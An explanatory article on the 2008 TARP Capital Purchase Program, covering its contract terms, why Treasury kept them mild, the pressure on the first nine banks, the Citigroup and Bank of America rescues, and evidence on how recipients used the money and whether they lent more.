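# Conditions attached to the TARP bank rescues and how banks escaped them

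## What was TARP, and what terms came with the money?

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was a $700 billion fund that the US government used to rescue banks, carmakers and the insurer American International Group (AIG) during the 2008 financial crisis. Congress created it on 3 October 2008 in the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (EESA). Through TARP's first programme, the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury Department bought shares in 707 banks. In return, the banks accepted limits on executive pay, dividends and share buybacks, and gave the government a claim on any recovery in their share prices. The largest banks repaid the money within about fourteen months, which freed them from most of those limits, but hundreds of small banks remained in the programme for years.

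### The crisis and the change of plan

The trouble began in mortgages. US house prices fell, borrowers with weak credit stopped paying, and the securities that banks had built out of their loans lost value that nobody could measure with confidence. In September 2008 the losses brought down one large institution after another. On 7 September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of US mortgage finance. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and a day later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened an $85 billion credit line to keep AIG alive. A money market fund that held Lehman debt fell below a dollar a share, its investors ran, and other funds hoarded cash instead of lending it to banks and companies. Banks also grew afraid of lending to each other. A standard gauge of that fear is the gap between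 the rate on one-month loans among banks and a benchmark for overnight rates. It stood at 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points in April 2007 and reached 3.41 points on 13 October 2008, according to SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009). (SIGTARP is the Special Inspector General for TARP, an auditor and law enforcement office.)

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson at first wanted to buy the bad mortgage assets, and on 20 September he sent Congress a three-page proposal to do so. The House of Representatives voted down the first bill on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell 777.68 points that day, its largest one-day points loss up to then. EESA, which Congress passed four days later, was broader than Paulson's draft and let Treasury choose what kind of financial instrument to buy and from which institution.

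Paulson used that latitude within two weeks. On 14 October Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead of mortgage assets. Buying the assets would have meant agreeing on prices for them without a working market, which Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke told SIGTARP could have taken months or longer. Two bank executives added that $700 billion would not have covered the banks' troubled assets anyway. Treasury publicly gave up the asset purchases on 12 November but kept the name "Troubled Asset Relief Program." SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011) attributes that decision partly to the pricing problem, which Treasury still had not solved.

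### Bank capital, preferred stock and warrants

A simple balance sheet shows the advantage of buying a bank's shares rather than its loans. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $92 of deposits and borrowing and $8 of its owners' money, which is its capital. If $5 of the loans go bad, capital shrinks to $3 and the depositors lose nothing. If $9 go bad, the bank owes more than it owns. Buying some of the loans at their true value leaves capital unchanged, while buying $3 of new shares immediately raises it from $8 to $11.

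Treasury bought preferred stock in the banks. Holders of preferred stock collect a fixed dividend before common shareholders get anything, but they are paid after depositors and lenders and usually have no vote. Common stock, the ordinary voting shares, absorbs losses first. Regulators counted preferred stock towards Tier 1 capital, their measure of a bank's stable and readily available capital, but by early 2009 investors had come to trust little besides common stock.

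Treasury also took warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price for a set period. A warrant pays off only if the share price rises above that price. Preferred stock alone would have given taxpayers a fixed dividend however well the bank recovered. Congress had required Treasury to take warrants from the firms it helped, with limited exceptions, according to SIGTARP's *Exiting TARP* (2011).

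### The standard contract

Treasury offered banks of every size much the same deal. Its outline for listed banks, U.S. Treasury's *TARP Capital Purchase Program Senior Preferred Stock and Warrants*, fills five pages. A bank could sell Treasury preferred stock worth between 1% and 3% of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. Risk-weighting counts safe holdings, such as cash and government bonds, for less than risky ones, so two banks of equal size could qualify for different sums. (In May 2009 Treasury raised the ceiling to 5% for banks with less than $500 million in assets.)

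The preferred stock paid 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. On the full $25 billion, this came to $1.25 billion a year, then $2.25 billion. The stock had no maturity date, so a bank never had to repay, but Treasury intended the higher rate to encourage repayment. At bank holding companies, the parent companies through which most large US banks operate, missed dividends accumulated and were still owed to Treasury. A bank that fell behind could not pay its common shareholders anything until it caught up. After six missed quarterly payments, Treasury gained the right to elect two directors. Otherwise, it could vote only on a few matters affecting its own shares, such as the creation of stock ranking above them.

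The term on early repayment changed the most in practice. For three years a bank could redeem the preferred stock only with money from a sale of new equity to other investors, and the sale had to raise at least 25% of Treasury's investment. WilmerHale's *Troubled Asset Relief Program Update*, a law firm's summary of the signed contracts, explains that a bank could redeem no more than the net cash it had raised. A bank with $100 million of TARP money that sold $25 million of new shares could therefore repay about $25 million early, and it had to raise the full $100 million to repay everything early. Share sales announced by 13 October 2008 did not count, and the bank's regulator had to approve every redemption.

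For the same three years, a bank needed Treasury's consent to buy back shares or raise its common dividend above the last regular quarterly amount from before 14 October 2008. It could keep paying dividends up to that amount while it held TARP money. Sandy Spring (2008), a regulatory filing by a bank that joined in December 2008, describes a typical limit of $0.24 a share per quarter until 5 December 2011, unless the bank redeemed the preferred stock or Treasury sold it first. Exceptions to the buyback rule included purchases for employee benefit plans and trading by a bank's brokerage arm.

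The pay limits came from section 111 of EESA, and the contract bound each bank to them for as long as Treasury held its debt or equity. Before receiving the money, the bank had to change any senior executive's pay arrangement that broke the rules, and the executives had to waive any claim against the government over the change. Treasury could also amend the contract on its own where a later federal statute required it, which mattered in February 2009, when Congress tightened the pay limits for banks that had already signed.

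The warrants ran for ten years and covered common stock worth 15% of the investment. Treasury could buy the stock at a fixed price, which was the average market price over the 20 trading days before the deal. If a bank received $100 million when its shares averaged $10, Treasury got the right to buy 1.5 million shares at $10. If the price later reached $16, that right was worth at least $9 million. Treasury agreed not to vote any shares it acquired this way. A bank that raised new equity equal to the whole investment by the end of 2009 could cancel half of the warrants.

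### Who took the money

On the afternoon of 13 October 2008, Paulson, Bernanke and other officials met the chief executives of nine institutions and told them to accept a combined $125 billion. All nine had signed by 6:25 that evening. Officials kept the terms mild partly because they wanted strong and weak banks to join together, so that taking the money would not mark any one bank as failing.

Treasury officials applied the size formula loosely from the start. JPMorgan Chase received the $25 billion maximum because 3% of its risk-weighted assets was $41.3 billion. Morgan Stanley got $10 billion, although 3% of its risk-weighted assets was only $8.9 billion. Wells Fargo received $25 billion because officials counted the assets of Wachovia, a failing bank that it was about to buy. Eight of the nine investments closed on 28 October. The ninth, $10 billion meant for the investment bank Merrill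 Lynch, did not close until Bank of America had completed its purchase of Merrill in January 2009.

Later entrants had to apply through their regulators, who judged whether each bank was viable without the money. By the time the programme closed to new investments in December 2009, Treasury had put in $204.9 billion. About 80% of it, $163.5 billion, went to 17 large banks, and nearly half of the total went to Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. Two thirds of the 707 recipients were community banks with less than $1 billion in assets, according to SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP’s Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015). A contract drafted in a hurry for nine large banks was therefore also used for hundreds of small lenders with far poorer access to new capital. The investment did better than most people had expected. By January 2015 Treasury had recovered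 $197.2 billion of principal, plus $12.1 billion in dividends and interest and $8 billion from warrants.

### The second rescues of Citigroup and Bank of America

Citigroup was in trouble again within four weeks of receiving its $25 billion. Its shares fell from about $14 on 3 November 2008 to $3.77 on 21 November, and corporate customers began withdrawing their deposits. The balance in the unit that handled cash for companies and governments shrank by $13.8 billion in one night. Citigroup asked the government to fully guarantee $306 billion of its troubled assets, and offered a fee of $20 billion in preferred stock with a 5% dividend.

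Officials rejected this and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which Citigroup accepted late on Sunday 23 November against the advice of many of its own managers. Treasury bought another $20 billion of preferred stock, this time at 8%. The government did guarantee the assets, a pool that came to $301 billion in the final agreement, but on very different terms:

- Citigroup bore the first $39.5 billion of losses, more than the $37 billion that officials had pegged as the expected loss, and 10% of any losses beyond that.
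- Treasury would cover up to $5 billion of the next losses, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, up to $10 billion after that.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of New York would lend against whatever remained in the pool, with no claim on Citigroup beyond the assets themselves.
- Citigroup paid for the guarantee with a further $7.059 billion of preferred stock, also at 8%.

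An official at the New York Fed told SIGTARP that the deal worked by persuading a nervous market that the government had taken the risk, although most of it stayed with Citigroup. Citigroup's share price rose the next trading day, and the Federal Reserve never had to lend under the arrangement. The sums were less scientific than the layers of loss suggest, since Paulson said the $20 billion figure was not based on any analysis specific to Citigroup. Still, officials could clearly set harder terms when a single bank needed help within days.

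Bank of America's second rescue grew out of its purchase of Merrill Lynch, which lost more than $15 billion in the last quarter of 2008. In December the bank's chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, considered abandoning the deal. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials feared it would destabilise both firms and the wider financial system if he did, and pressed him to go ahead. Lewis then asked for a written promise of support to show the board. The House Oversight Committee's *SIGTARP Report Confirms Conclusions from Oversight Committee Investigation* recounts that Paulson refused, saying that the government had not yet decided on the aid and that the bank would have had to disclose a written promise.

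In January 2009, Treasury bought another $20 billion of preferred stock from Bank of America, and the government announced that it would share losses on $118 billion of the bank's assets. The government and the bank never signed a final loss-sharing agreement. Bank of America asked to drop the arrangement in May 2009 and later paid $425 million, partly for the benefit it had received from the announcement alone.

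Each bank now held $45 billion of TARP capital. Treasury classed the second round as exceptional assistance, which later placed pay at both banks under a Treasury official known as the Special Master. SIGTARP's *Initial Report to the United States Congress* (2009) rated the new contracts far superior to the earlier ones on oversight, because Treasury had accepted SIGTARP's advice to add language on transparency.

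### What each condition rested on

For ordinary recipients, Congress had required only the pay limits and the warrants. Treasury set the other terms by contract, and almost all of them applied only while it owned the preferred stock. The three-year bar on early repayment therefore also kept the other limits in force. In February 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act (ARRA) abolished the waiting period. A bank could then end the dividend freeze, the buyback limit and the pay rules together by repaying, if its regulators allowed it.

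| Condition | Legal source | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend to Treasury of 5%, then 9% | Contract | Redemption of the preferred stock; if Treasury sold the stock, the bank owed the dividend to the buyer |
| No repayment for three years without new equity | Contract | ARRA, in February 2009 |
| No increase in the common dividend without consent | Contract | The third anniversary, full redemption, or Treasury's sale of all the preferred stock |
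| No share buybacks without consent | Contract | The same three events |
| No common dividends or buybacks while payments to preferred shareholders were overdue | Contract | Payment of the overdue sum, or redemption |
| Limits on senior executives' pay | Statute (EESA, tightened by ARRA), repeated in the contract | The end of Treasury's investment in the bank |
| Special Master's review of pay after exceptional assistance | Statute and Treasury rules | Repayment of the exceptional assistance |
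| Warrants | Statute; the contract set the price and number | Repurchase by the bank at fair market value, sale and exercise by a new owner, or expiry after ten years |
| Two directors after six missed dividends | Contract | Payment of all overdue dividends |
| Treasury's access to the bank's books through its regulator | Contract | A fall in Treasury's holding below 10% of the original investment |

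## Why were the October 2008 terms so mild?

Treasury wanted strong banks to take the money along with weak ones, but Congress had given it no power to force them. Strong banks could manage without government capital, so harsh terms would have kept them away. If only weak banks had signed up, people would have taken TARP money as a sign that a bank was in trouble. That could have set off the runs by lenders and depositors that Treasury was trying to stop.

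Bankers had worried about this stigma long before TARP. From late 2007, Paulson urged the heads of large financial firms to raise capital, but most resisted, partly for fear of looking vulnerable, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* by Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who all helped design the Capital Purchase Program at Treasury. The AIG rescue then gave shareholders a second reason for fear, because the government took rights to about 80% of the company in return. Paulson did not want ownership on that scale either, and when he announced the bank investments he called government stakes in private companies "objectionable to most Americans – me included" (Paulson 2008).

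### How a rescue can mark a bank as weak

Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. Suppose a strong bank holds loans worth $100 and a weak bank holds loans worth $80. Each wants to sell its loans to pay for new lending that would earn a profit of $5. Investors know that half of all banks are weak but not which half, so they offer $90. The strong bank would lose $10 on the sale and earn only $5 on the new lending, so it keeps its loans. Investors realise that only weak banks are still selling and cut their offer to $80. The weak bank sells at that price, but the strong bank still won't sell, so it makes no new loans.

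Thomas Philippon and Vasiliki Skreta, and separately Jean Tirole, published models in 2012 in which the government restarts such a market by taking the worst assets out of it. If the government buys the weak bank's loans, investors know that the loans still on sale are good and will pay $100 for them. The strong bank then sells and earns its $5. But the weak bank could also go to private investors and pass for strong. To prevent this, the government must knowingly overpay, giving the weak bank $100 for loans worth $80. The same reasoning applies to sales of new shares, since investors suspect that a bank selling shares knows something bad about itself.

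*Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2020) adds a second round of funding. Each firm in the model has one asset to sell in each of two periods. The two assets are equally good, and only the firm knows how good. The government offers a bailout only in the first period. Investors see which firms took it and offer those firms less for their second asset.

Harsh conditions make this stigma worse. Suppose each bank borrows $100 from short-term lenders, who charge 3% a year if they think a bank is strong, 7% if they think it is weak, and 5% if they cannot tell. Before counting any conditions, government capital is worth $3 a year to the strong bank and $7 to the weak one.

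- **Conditions that cost a bank $0.50 a year:** both banks join. The strong bank gains $2.50. It could refuse the money to prove its strength, but that would save it only $2 in interest.
- **Conditions that cost $2:** the strong bank would gain $1 by joining and $2 by refusing, so it refuses. Lenders now know that the bank in the programme is weak and charge it 7%. The weak bank still joins, but the $5 it gains barely exceeds the $4 it could have saved by passing for strong.
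- **Conditions that cost $6:** nobody joins. The weak bank would gain $1 and pay $2 more in interest for revealing its condition.

Treasury was aiming for the first outcome. Even in that case, the strong bank joins only because the terms are generous enough to make up for losing the chance to stand apart from weaker rivals. In the model of Che and colleagues, some strong firms refuse a bailout to signal their strength, and the market recovers late. Alternatively, strong firms take the money and then stay away from investors, and the recovery does not last. Offering several bailout programmes makes the stigma worse, presumably because each firm's choice gives investors another clue about its strength. On this reasoning, Treasury was right to offer every bank the same contract, since separate terms for weak banks would have revealed to investors which banks were weak.

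### Terms designed for wide take-up

Treasury staff wrote the term sheets in four days, from 9 to 13 October, according to Phillip Swagel, then the department's chief economist (Swagel 2009). They had been working on a plan to match private investors' money with equal sums on similar terms, which would have let the market set the price. Officials dropped the idea because by early October few banks could raise private capital on any terms they would accept. Without a market price to copy, they picked one that would appeal to banks with no urgent need of money, and Swagel calls the resulting terms "attractive, not punitive".

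Officials first planned a 5% dividend, with the effective rate rising by about one percentage point each year a bank kept the money. After consulting others, including the investor Warren Buffett, Paulson replaced the yearly rises with a single increase after five years. Officials knew banks would have had to pay more in the market. They let banks keep paying dividends to common shareholders because, as Jester and colleagues explain, they believed a ban would deter many institutions from taking part. They chose non-voting stock partly because healthy banks would be reluctant to take on the government as a business partner. They also set no lending targets.

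The Federal Reserve also made a concession. Under its rules, preferred stock did not count as Tier 1 capital if missed dividends accumulated. Treasury refused to give up its claim to missed dividends, so the Fed changed the rule. In exchange, a bank that repaid Treasury was supposed to replace the money with other Tier 1 capital.

Pay was the most contentious term. Critics on the left and right wanted stricter limits than EESA's. Treasury's designers feared that if the government appeared to be controlling pay, as it does in nationalised banks, the programme would carry a stigma and banks would stay away. The first round of investments offers little evidence on whether they were right. Paulson told an interviewer, in a transcript that Adweek published, that nobody at the meeting with the nine chief executives had spent time debating pay. But the limits proposed that day were light, and the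 chief executives had little choice about accepting them.

Most banks did not take part, even though the terms were easy. By Swagel's count, nearly 8,500 were eligible, and 707 of them, or about 8%, eventually joined. The low number is hard to interpret, because regulators screened applicants and Congress tightened the pay limits in February 2009. Participation was much broader when measured by assets. The first nine institutions alone held close to half of the banking system's assets, and Treasury had invested $194.2 billion in 317 institutions by 27 January 2009.

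### The meeting of 13 October

Treasury used more than generous terms to get banks to take part. It had asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to choose the first nine institutions and the amounts, to limit political interference. On Sunday 12 October, Paulson telephoned their chief executives and asked them to come to Washington the next day. Officials set aside nine private offices in the Treasury building so that each executive could call his board and sign the same afternoon.

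The bankers met with Paulson, Bernanke, New York Fed President Timothy Geithner and FDIC Chairman Sheila Bair. Officials had expected to need several hours to persuade them, but the meeting took about one hour, a reporter said in an interview carried by WVIA (2008). Paulson spoke first, then Geithner and others explained the details. The officials argued that the nine banks should take the money as a group, for the "good of the country," whether or not each bank needed it.

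They had also prepared a blunter argument. SIGTARP found draft talking points for Paulson to use with any reluctant executive, including the line "your regulator will require it anyway." A version released under freedom of information law, which CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009) quotes, has "in any circumstance" instead of "anyway" and adds that opting out was not tenable because it would leave a bank "vulnerable and exposed." Paulson told SIGTARP that, if necessary, he would have made clear to the nine that they had no choice. One executive got that impression at the meeting. Another told his board to take all the time it needed, but said that the government would still expect a signed agreement by the end of the day. A federal regulator, however, told SIGTARP that officials strongly encouraged the banks but did not force them. The joint statement that the Federal Reserve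 (2008) published the next day described the programme as "voluntary".

Wells Fargo's chairman, Richard Kovacevich, has given the most hostile account. In a speech at Stanford, he said that when he began to object, Paulson pointed out that Bernanke, the bank's regulator, was sitting beside him and would declare Wells Fargo "capital deficient Monday morning" if it refused the money. Wells Fargo had a triple-A credit rating at the time, and such a finding would have stopped its purchase of Wachovia. "It was truly a godfather moment," Kovacevich said. Future of Capitalism (2012) took these remarks from a report by the economist John Taylor. The quotation is second-hand and may not be exact, since the meeting took place on a Monday, but its substance fits the talking points.

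Swagel uses the same film to argue the reverse, that Treasury offered "a deal so attractive that banks would be unwise to refuse it" and did not intimidate anyone. Most of the nine banks needed little persuading, and one executive remembered others calling the funds "cheap money."

The two accounts can be reconciled. Treasury could not legally make a healthy bank sell it shares, but regulators can require a bank to hold more capital. In October 2008, a bank under such an order would have struggled to find that capital anywhere but Treasury. The programme was therefore voluntary mainly in form for the nine banks, which weakens the claim that Treasury had to offer them easy terms. The claim is stronger for the thousands of banks that came later, because officials could not call them all into a meeting and had planned to offer them the same terms.

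Mixing strong and weak banks also required officials to be less than candid. On 14 October Paulson, Bernanke and Bair jointly described the nine banks as healthy. Yet Paulson told SIGTARP that he had worried at the time that one of them might fail, and that he knew of no independent assessment of their condition. Days before the statement, the rating agency Moody's had put the long-term debt of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs on watch for a possible downgrade. The only lesson SIGTARP drew from its audit was that officials should describe such programmes more carefully, because accuracy makes them more credible. That is fair, but full accuracy would have defeated the purpose of including strong and weak banks together.

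It is unclear how many investors were misled by the mixing of strong and weak banks. Kovacevich, the former Wells Fargo chairman, argues in *The Financial Crisis* (2014) that markets already knew which banks were in trouble from share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt, and that giving money to all banks only made them all look weak. He cites a 40% fall in the Dow Jones index within two months, but the index fell less than 10%, from 9,387 at the close on 13 October to about 8,600 in mid-December. Citigroup is better evidence for his view. It took the same money on the same terms as JPMorgan Chase, and investors and depositors still singled it out within four weeks.

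The market for loans between banks did improve. The gap between interbank and overnight rates, which had peaked on the day of the meeting, fell to 1 percentage point, according to Swagel, but this was still twice its level before Lehman failed. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the share purchases, because the FDIC began guaranteeing new bank debt at the same time.

### The price of mild terms

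Three weeks before the meeting, Buffett had agreed to invest $5 billion in Goldman Sachs. His preferred stock paid 10% a year, twice Treasury's rate. His warrants covered common stock worth as much as his investment, while Treasury's covered stock worth 15% of its investment. If the first nine institutions had paid Buffett's dividend rate on their $125 billion, Treasury would have collected an extra $6.25 billion a year. Swagel accepts that Treasury overpaid compared with Buffett, and says it did so to get many banks to take part quickly.

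The Congressional Oversight Panel, which reported to Congress on TARP, published a fuller estimate in February 2009 in *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009). It found that for every $100 Treasury spent in its ten largest TARP deals, Treasury received assets worth $66 on average when the deals were announced. The panel put the shortfall on the first $254 billion of spending at $78 billion. Not all of this shortfall came from the October terms, because the Capital Purchase Program had paid out less than $200 billion by then, so the total must include rescues of firms in worse condition, such as AIG. The panel also acknowledged that Treasury might have had valid policy reasons for paying too much. The models of adverse selection provide one such reason, because in them the market restarts only if the government overpays.

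It is harder to settle whether the public got enough in return, and Veronesi and Zingales changed their answer. *Paulson's Gift* (2008) estimated that the October measures had raised the value of banks' financial claims, meaning their shares and debts, by $133 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $112 billion to $135 billion. On these figures, leaving aside any benefit to the wider financial system, the plan had merely moved money from taxpayers to investors. The journal version, *Paulson's gift* (2010), estimated a gain of $130 billion but a cost of only $21 billion to $44 billion. Veronesi and Zingales attribute the net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion to a lower risk of bankruptcy. They estimate that bankruptcy would have destroyed 22% of a bank's enterprise value, roughly the combined worth of its shares and debt.

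The later estimate supports the intervention as a whole, but it does not show that the terms had to be so easy. Swagel notes that most of the "gift" came from the debt guarantees, not the share purchases. Treasury also did not have to persuade the biggest winners, including bondholders of the three former investment banks, who had no say in whether a bank signed.

The programme's designers at Treasury point out that the government eventually made money. Jester and colleagues count $275 billion in proceeds from the $250 billion committed to the Capital Purchase Program and other direct bank programmes. That is a reasonable reply to people who predicted heavy losses, but it does little to rebut the charge that Treasury overpaid, because an investor who charges too little for a risk can still make a profit if the worst does not happen.

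### Could Treasury have asked for more?

Britain set stricter terms. On the same Monday as the Washington meeting, the British government announced £37 billion of capital for Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. Most of it was to buy ordinary shares, and the rest was to buy preference shares paying 12% a year. The banks could pay no ordinary dividends until they had redeemed the preference shares, and their directors would receive no cash bonuses for 2008. Barclays took no government capital. Instead, at the end of October, it arranged to raise up to £7.3 billion privately, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and agreed to pay 14% a year on part of it.

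Barclays turned down government capital, as Treasury feared strong American banks would, and paid a high price to raise the money privately. If the aim is a better-capitalised banking system, that is hardly a failure. Treasury's designers reply that private money was not available because the public equity markets were essentially closed to even the strongest banks. Their own account suggests some exceptions. In the weeks before the meeting, Goldman Sachs had raised $5 billion in a public offering on top of Buffett's $5 billion, and Morgan Stanley had secured a commitment of about $9 billion from a Japanese bank. Few others could have done the same, and markets were worse by mid-October.

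Luigi Zingales, who co-wrote *Paulson's gift*, had proposed making the banks' creditors pay instead, by converting some of what they were owed into shares. This would have required a change in bankruptcy law. The last major change had taken years of debate, and Swagel dismisses the idea that Congress could have passed another during a panic. He is similarly blunt about full public ownership, writing that Paulson would have won "zero votes" from House Republicans for anything that opponents could portray as nationalising the banks. Treasury also still needed Congress to release the second $350 billion of TARP.

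Neither objection rules out a stricter version of the contract Treasury used. Treasury could have asked the nine banks for an 8% dividend on its preferred stock, as it did when Citigroup came back for more money in November, or required them to suspend dividends to common shareholders. Stigma is a weak argument against such terms, because accepting them reveals a bank's weakness only when strong banks can refuse, and officials were ready to tell all nine that they could not. If all nine had stopped their common dividends on the same day, investors would have learned nothing about any one of them.

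The best explanation for the mild terms is that officials did not know whether their threat would work. The chief executives needed their boards' approval, and directors might well have resisted a deal that was plainly bad for shareholders. A public fight between Treasury and a large bank would have been dangerous that week. Cheap capital made it easy for the banks to comply. This seems a good reason for Treasury to have been cautious about the dividend rate it charged, but a weaker reason to have let the banks keep paying cash to shareholders.

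Time was the other constraint. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, suggest designing bank assistance before a crisis, when the choices can be more thoughtful and less political. Treasury had started to do this in the spring of 2008, when Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do in a financial emergency. Buying stakes in banks was one of its four options. The memo went through more than a dozen drafts, but Treasury did not finish a term sheet for buying those stakes until the day the nine chief executives arrived to sign it.

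## What could banks do with the money?

A bank that signed Treasury's contract could use the money for almost anything banks normally do, including making loans, buying securities, paying off its own debts, taking over a rival or holding the cash against future losses. In the opening clauses of the contract, U.S. Treasury's *Securities Purchase Agreement*, the bank "agrees to expand the flow of credit to U.S. consumers and businesses". But the contract set no amount or deadline for that lending, and the bank did not have to keep the money in a separate account or tell anyone how it had used it. The firm limits on spending applied to payments to executives and shareholders.

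Some bankers were openly uninterested in the stated purpose of increasing lending. In November 2008, John Hope III, the chairman of Whitney National Bank in New Orleans, asked a room of Wall Street analysts, "Make more loans?", according to Common Dreams' *A Bank Bailout That Works* (2009). Whitney's parent company received $300 million from Treasury the following month.

### Why Treasury set no lending target

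Treasury's main argument against tracking the money was that cash is fungible, meaning any dollar can replace any other. Suppose a bank plans to make $50 million of new loans and then receives $20 million from Treasury. It can put Treasury's cash into those loans and use the $20 million this frees up to buy another bank. It could then truthfully report that all of its TARP money went into loans, although it lent no more than it had planned.

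A target for total lending would have avoided this problem, because Treasury would only have had to check the size of each bank's loan book. But a target, like any harsh condition, might have discouraged banks from taking the money. It could also have led to bad loans, because good borrowers want less credit in a recession and a bank with a quota has to turn to worse ones. Japan had a similar problem in the 1990s, when politicians pushed rescued banks to lend to well-connected firms.

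A lending target would also have worked against the programme's other aim, to make banks safer. In the earlier example, a bank with $100 of loans sees its capital rise from $8 to $11. If it then borrows enough to expand its loans to $137.50, its capital is back at 8% of its loans and its depositors are no better protected than before. Bankers complained that officials wanted both at once. One bank wrote to SIGTARP that while some policymakers were urging banks to lend more, regulators expected them to hold "significantly higher capital ratios" in case of a long recession.

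Fortune's *Study* (2012) more cynically describes the talk of new lending as cover for an unpopular rescue of Wall Street. It points out that the government already knew how to encourage loans by guaranteeing them. Whatever officials privately hoped, the charge is hard to rebut because the promise of new lending included no figure.

### The dispute over reporting

In one of its first recommendations, SIGTARP asked Treasury only to make banks report how they used the money, not to dictate its use. Treasury refused, except in its agreements with Citigroup, Bank of America and AIG. Neil Barofsky, the Special Inspector General, told a House committee that Treasury had called such reports "meaningless" because money is fungible. Treasury still held this position in a letter of 2 July 2009, which Senator Charles Grassley quotes in *Questions from Senator Grassley* (2009). The Congressional Oversight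 Panel's first report, in December 2008, had also asked what banks were doing with the money.

SIGTARP therefore began its own survey on 5 February 2009, writing to 364 recipients, 360 of them in the Capital Purchase Program. It asked open-ended questions about what they had done with the money and what they planned to do. All of them replied, and SIGTARP (2009) published the results in July. Most banks named several uses, so the rows below overlap.

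| Reported use | All 360 banks | The 14 with over $100 billion in assets | The 68 with under $100 million in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 300 (83%) | 14 | 54 |
| Capital cushion or other reserves | 156 (43%) | 2 | 32 |
| Investments, mostly mortgage-backed securities | 110 (31%) | 10 | 12 |
| Repaying debt | 52 (14%) | 0 | 11 |
| Buying other banks | 15 (4%) | 3 | 1 |

The answers varied greatly in precision. One bank reported using $55 million to pay down a credit line, and another cited a single property loan of $820,000. Many said little more than that they had lent to creditworthy customers. Only 44 banks had kept the money separate from their other funds, and more than half of those that had physically set it aside said this was temporary. About 40% of the banks had received their money in January, sometimes only weeks before SIGTARP's letter arrived.

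SIGTARP did not check the answers, and it warned that they gave only a rough indication of how banks had used the money. Banks had an obvious reason to stress lending, because Congress wanted to hear about it. All 14 of the largest did so, while only two of them mentioned building a cushion. SIGTARP also asked banks what they had been able to do only because of the money. Fewer than half answered this, although it was the most useful question in the letter. Of the 163 that did, 106 said they would have lent less without TARP.

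Treasury replied that even tracing a dollar to a particular loan would not show that the money had any effect if the bank would have made the loan anyway. SIGTARP answered that a family that deposits all its wages in one account cannot say which pay cheque covered which bill, but can say what it did with a large bonus. It added that an auditor could verify many of the reported uses, such as repaying a specific debt.

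Treasury was right that such reports cannot show how much lending TARP caused, but that is a poor reason not to ask for them. Taxpayers might reasonably want to know that a bank had used their money to buy a competitor, even if it could have afforded the purchase anyway. The survey also showed that every recipient could manage such reporting. In Senate testimony that September, Barofsky (2009) accepted that Treasury had to weigh openness against its wish for wide participation, but argued that it should default to more disclosure. SIGTARP later put the banks' individual answers online as *Use Of Funds Survey Responses*.

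Treasury preferred to collect figures on each recipient's lending. These did not rely on a bank's own account of where its TARP dollars went, but they left out acquisitions, securities and cash held in reserve. In 2010 Treasury partly relented and began an annual survey of how recipients had used their capital.

### Did TARP banks lend more?

TARP banks cut their lending more than other banks of similar size. Between the third quarter of 2008 and the end of 2010, TARP banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets cut lending by 11.9%, while other banks of that size cut it by 6%. Among banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets, TARP banks cut lending by 8.9% and the others by 1.2%. Lin, Liu and Srinivasan (2018), in *Unintended Consequences of Government Bailouts*, take these figures from Treasury's quarterly report. Lending fell by 9.5% at banks with more than $100 billion in assets,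 but all of them took TARP money, so there is no comparison group.

However, the banks that took the money were already weaker. The median recipient had Tier 1 capital equal to 10.1% of its risk-weighted assets in September 2008, compared with 13.4% at other banks. Weak banks tend to cut lending in a recession, and these might have cut even more without TARP. Economists have tried several ways to estimate what would have happened, and they disagree.

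Li (2013), in *TARP funds distribution and bank loan supply*, used banks' political connections to estimate how TARP money affected lending. The average bank with a below-median capital ratio had about a 9% chance of getting TARP money. The chance rose to 14% if its local member of Congress sat on the House subcommittee that oversaw bank regulators, and to 27% if one of its executives was a director of a Federal Reserve Bank or branch. These connections should not directly affect local demand for loans, so if connected banks lent more after October 2008, the likely reason is that more of them had received TARP money.

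By this method, TARP raised lending at the less well-capitalised banks by 4.8% of their total assets over three quarters, or about $2.54 for every dollar Treasury invested. Banks typically had about $8 of loans for each dollar of capital, so they needed roughly a third of the new capital to support these loans and kept the rest as a cushion. Li ran the same test on two periods before TARP, 2001–02 and 2006–07, and found that connections made no difference to lending. This makes it less likely that connected banks lent more under TARP simply because demand for their loans was stronger.

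Li's best-known figure, $404 billion of additional loans, is much less reliable. The banks in the estimate received $37.9 billion and made about $96 billion of extra loans. The other three quarters of the total comes from assuming that better-capitalised and much larger banks responded in the same way, although Li left the eight largest out of the estimate.

Lin and colleagues studied these larger banks and found the opposite. Using data on syndicated loans, which are large corporate loans shared among several banks, they compared changes in different banks' lending to the same company, since a company that wants to borrow less should borrow less from all of its banks. Between 2005–07 and 2009–11, TARP banks reduced their lending to companies that depended on them by about 8% relative to other lenders. The cuts were deepest at banks with low capital, the kind where Li had found growth.

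The study offers two explanations. Large banks hoarded cash, and they feared legal trouble because taking TARP money exposed them to investigations that could continue after they repaid it. The estimated effect of TARP shrank by almost half when the study controlled for each bank's predicted likelihood of a future fine. Share prices also supported the pessimistic result. Companies whose main bank won TARP approval lost about 1.4% of their value, relative to other companies, in the three days around the announcement. But research from the Rotterdam School of Management concludes that the capital injections did benefit corporate borrowers.

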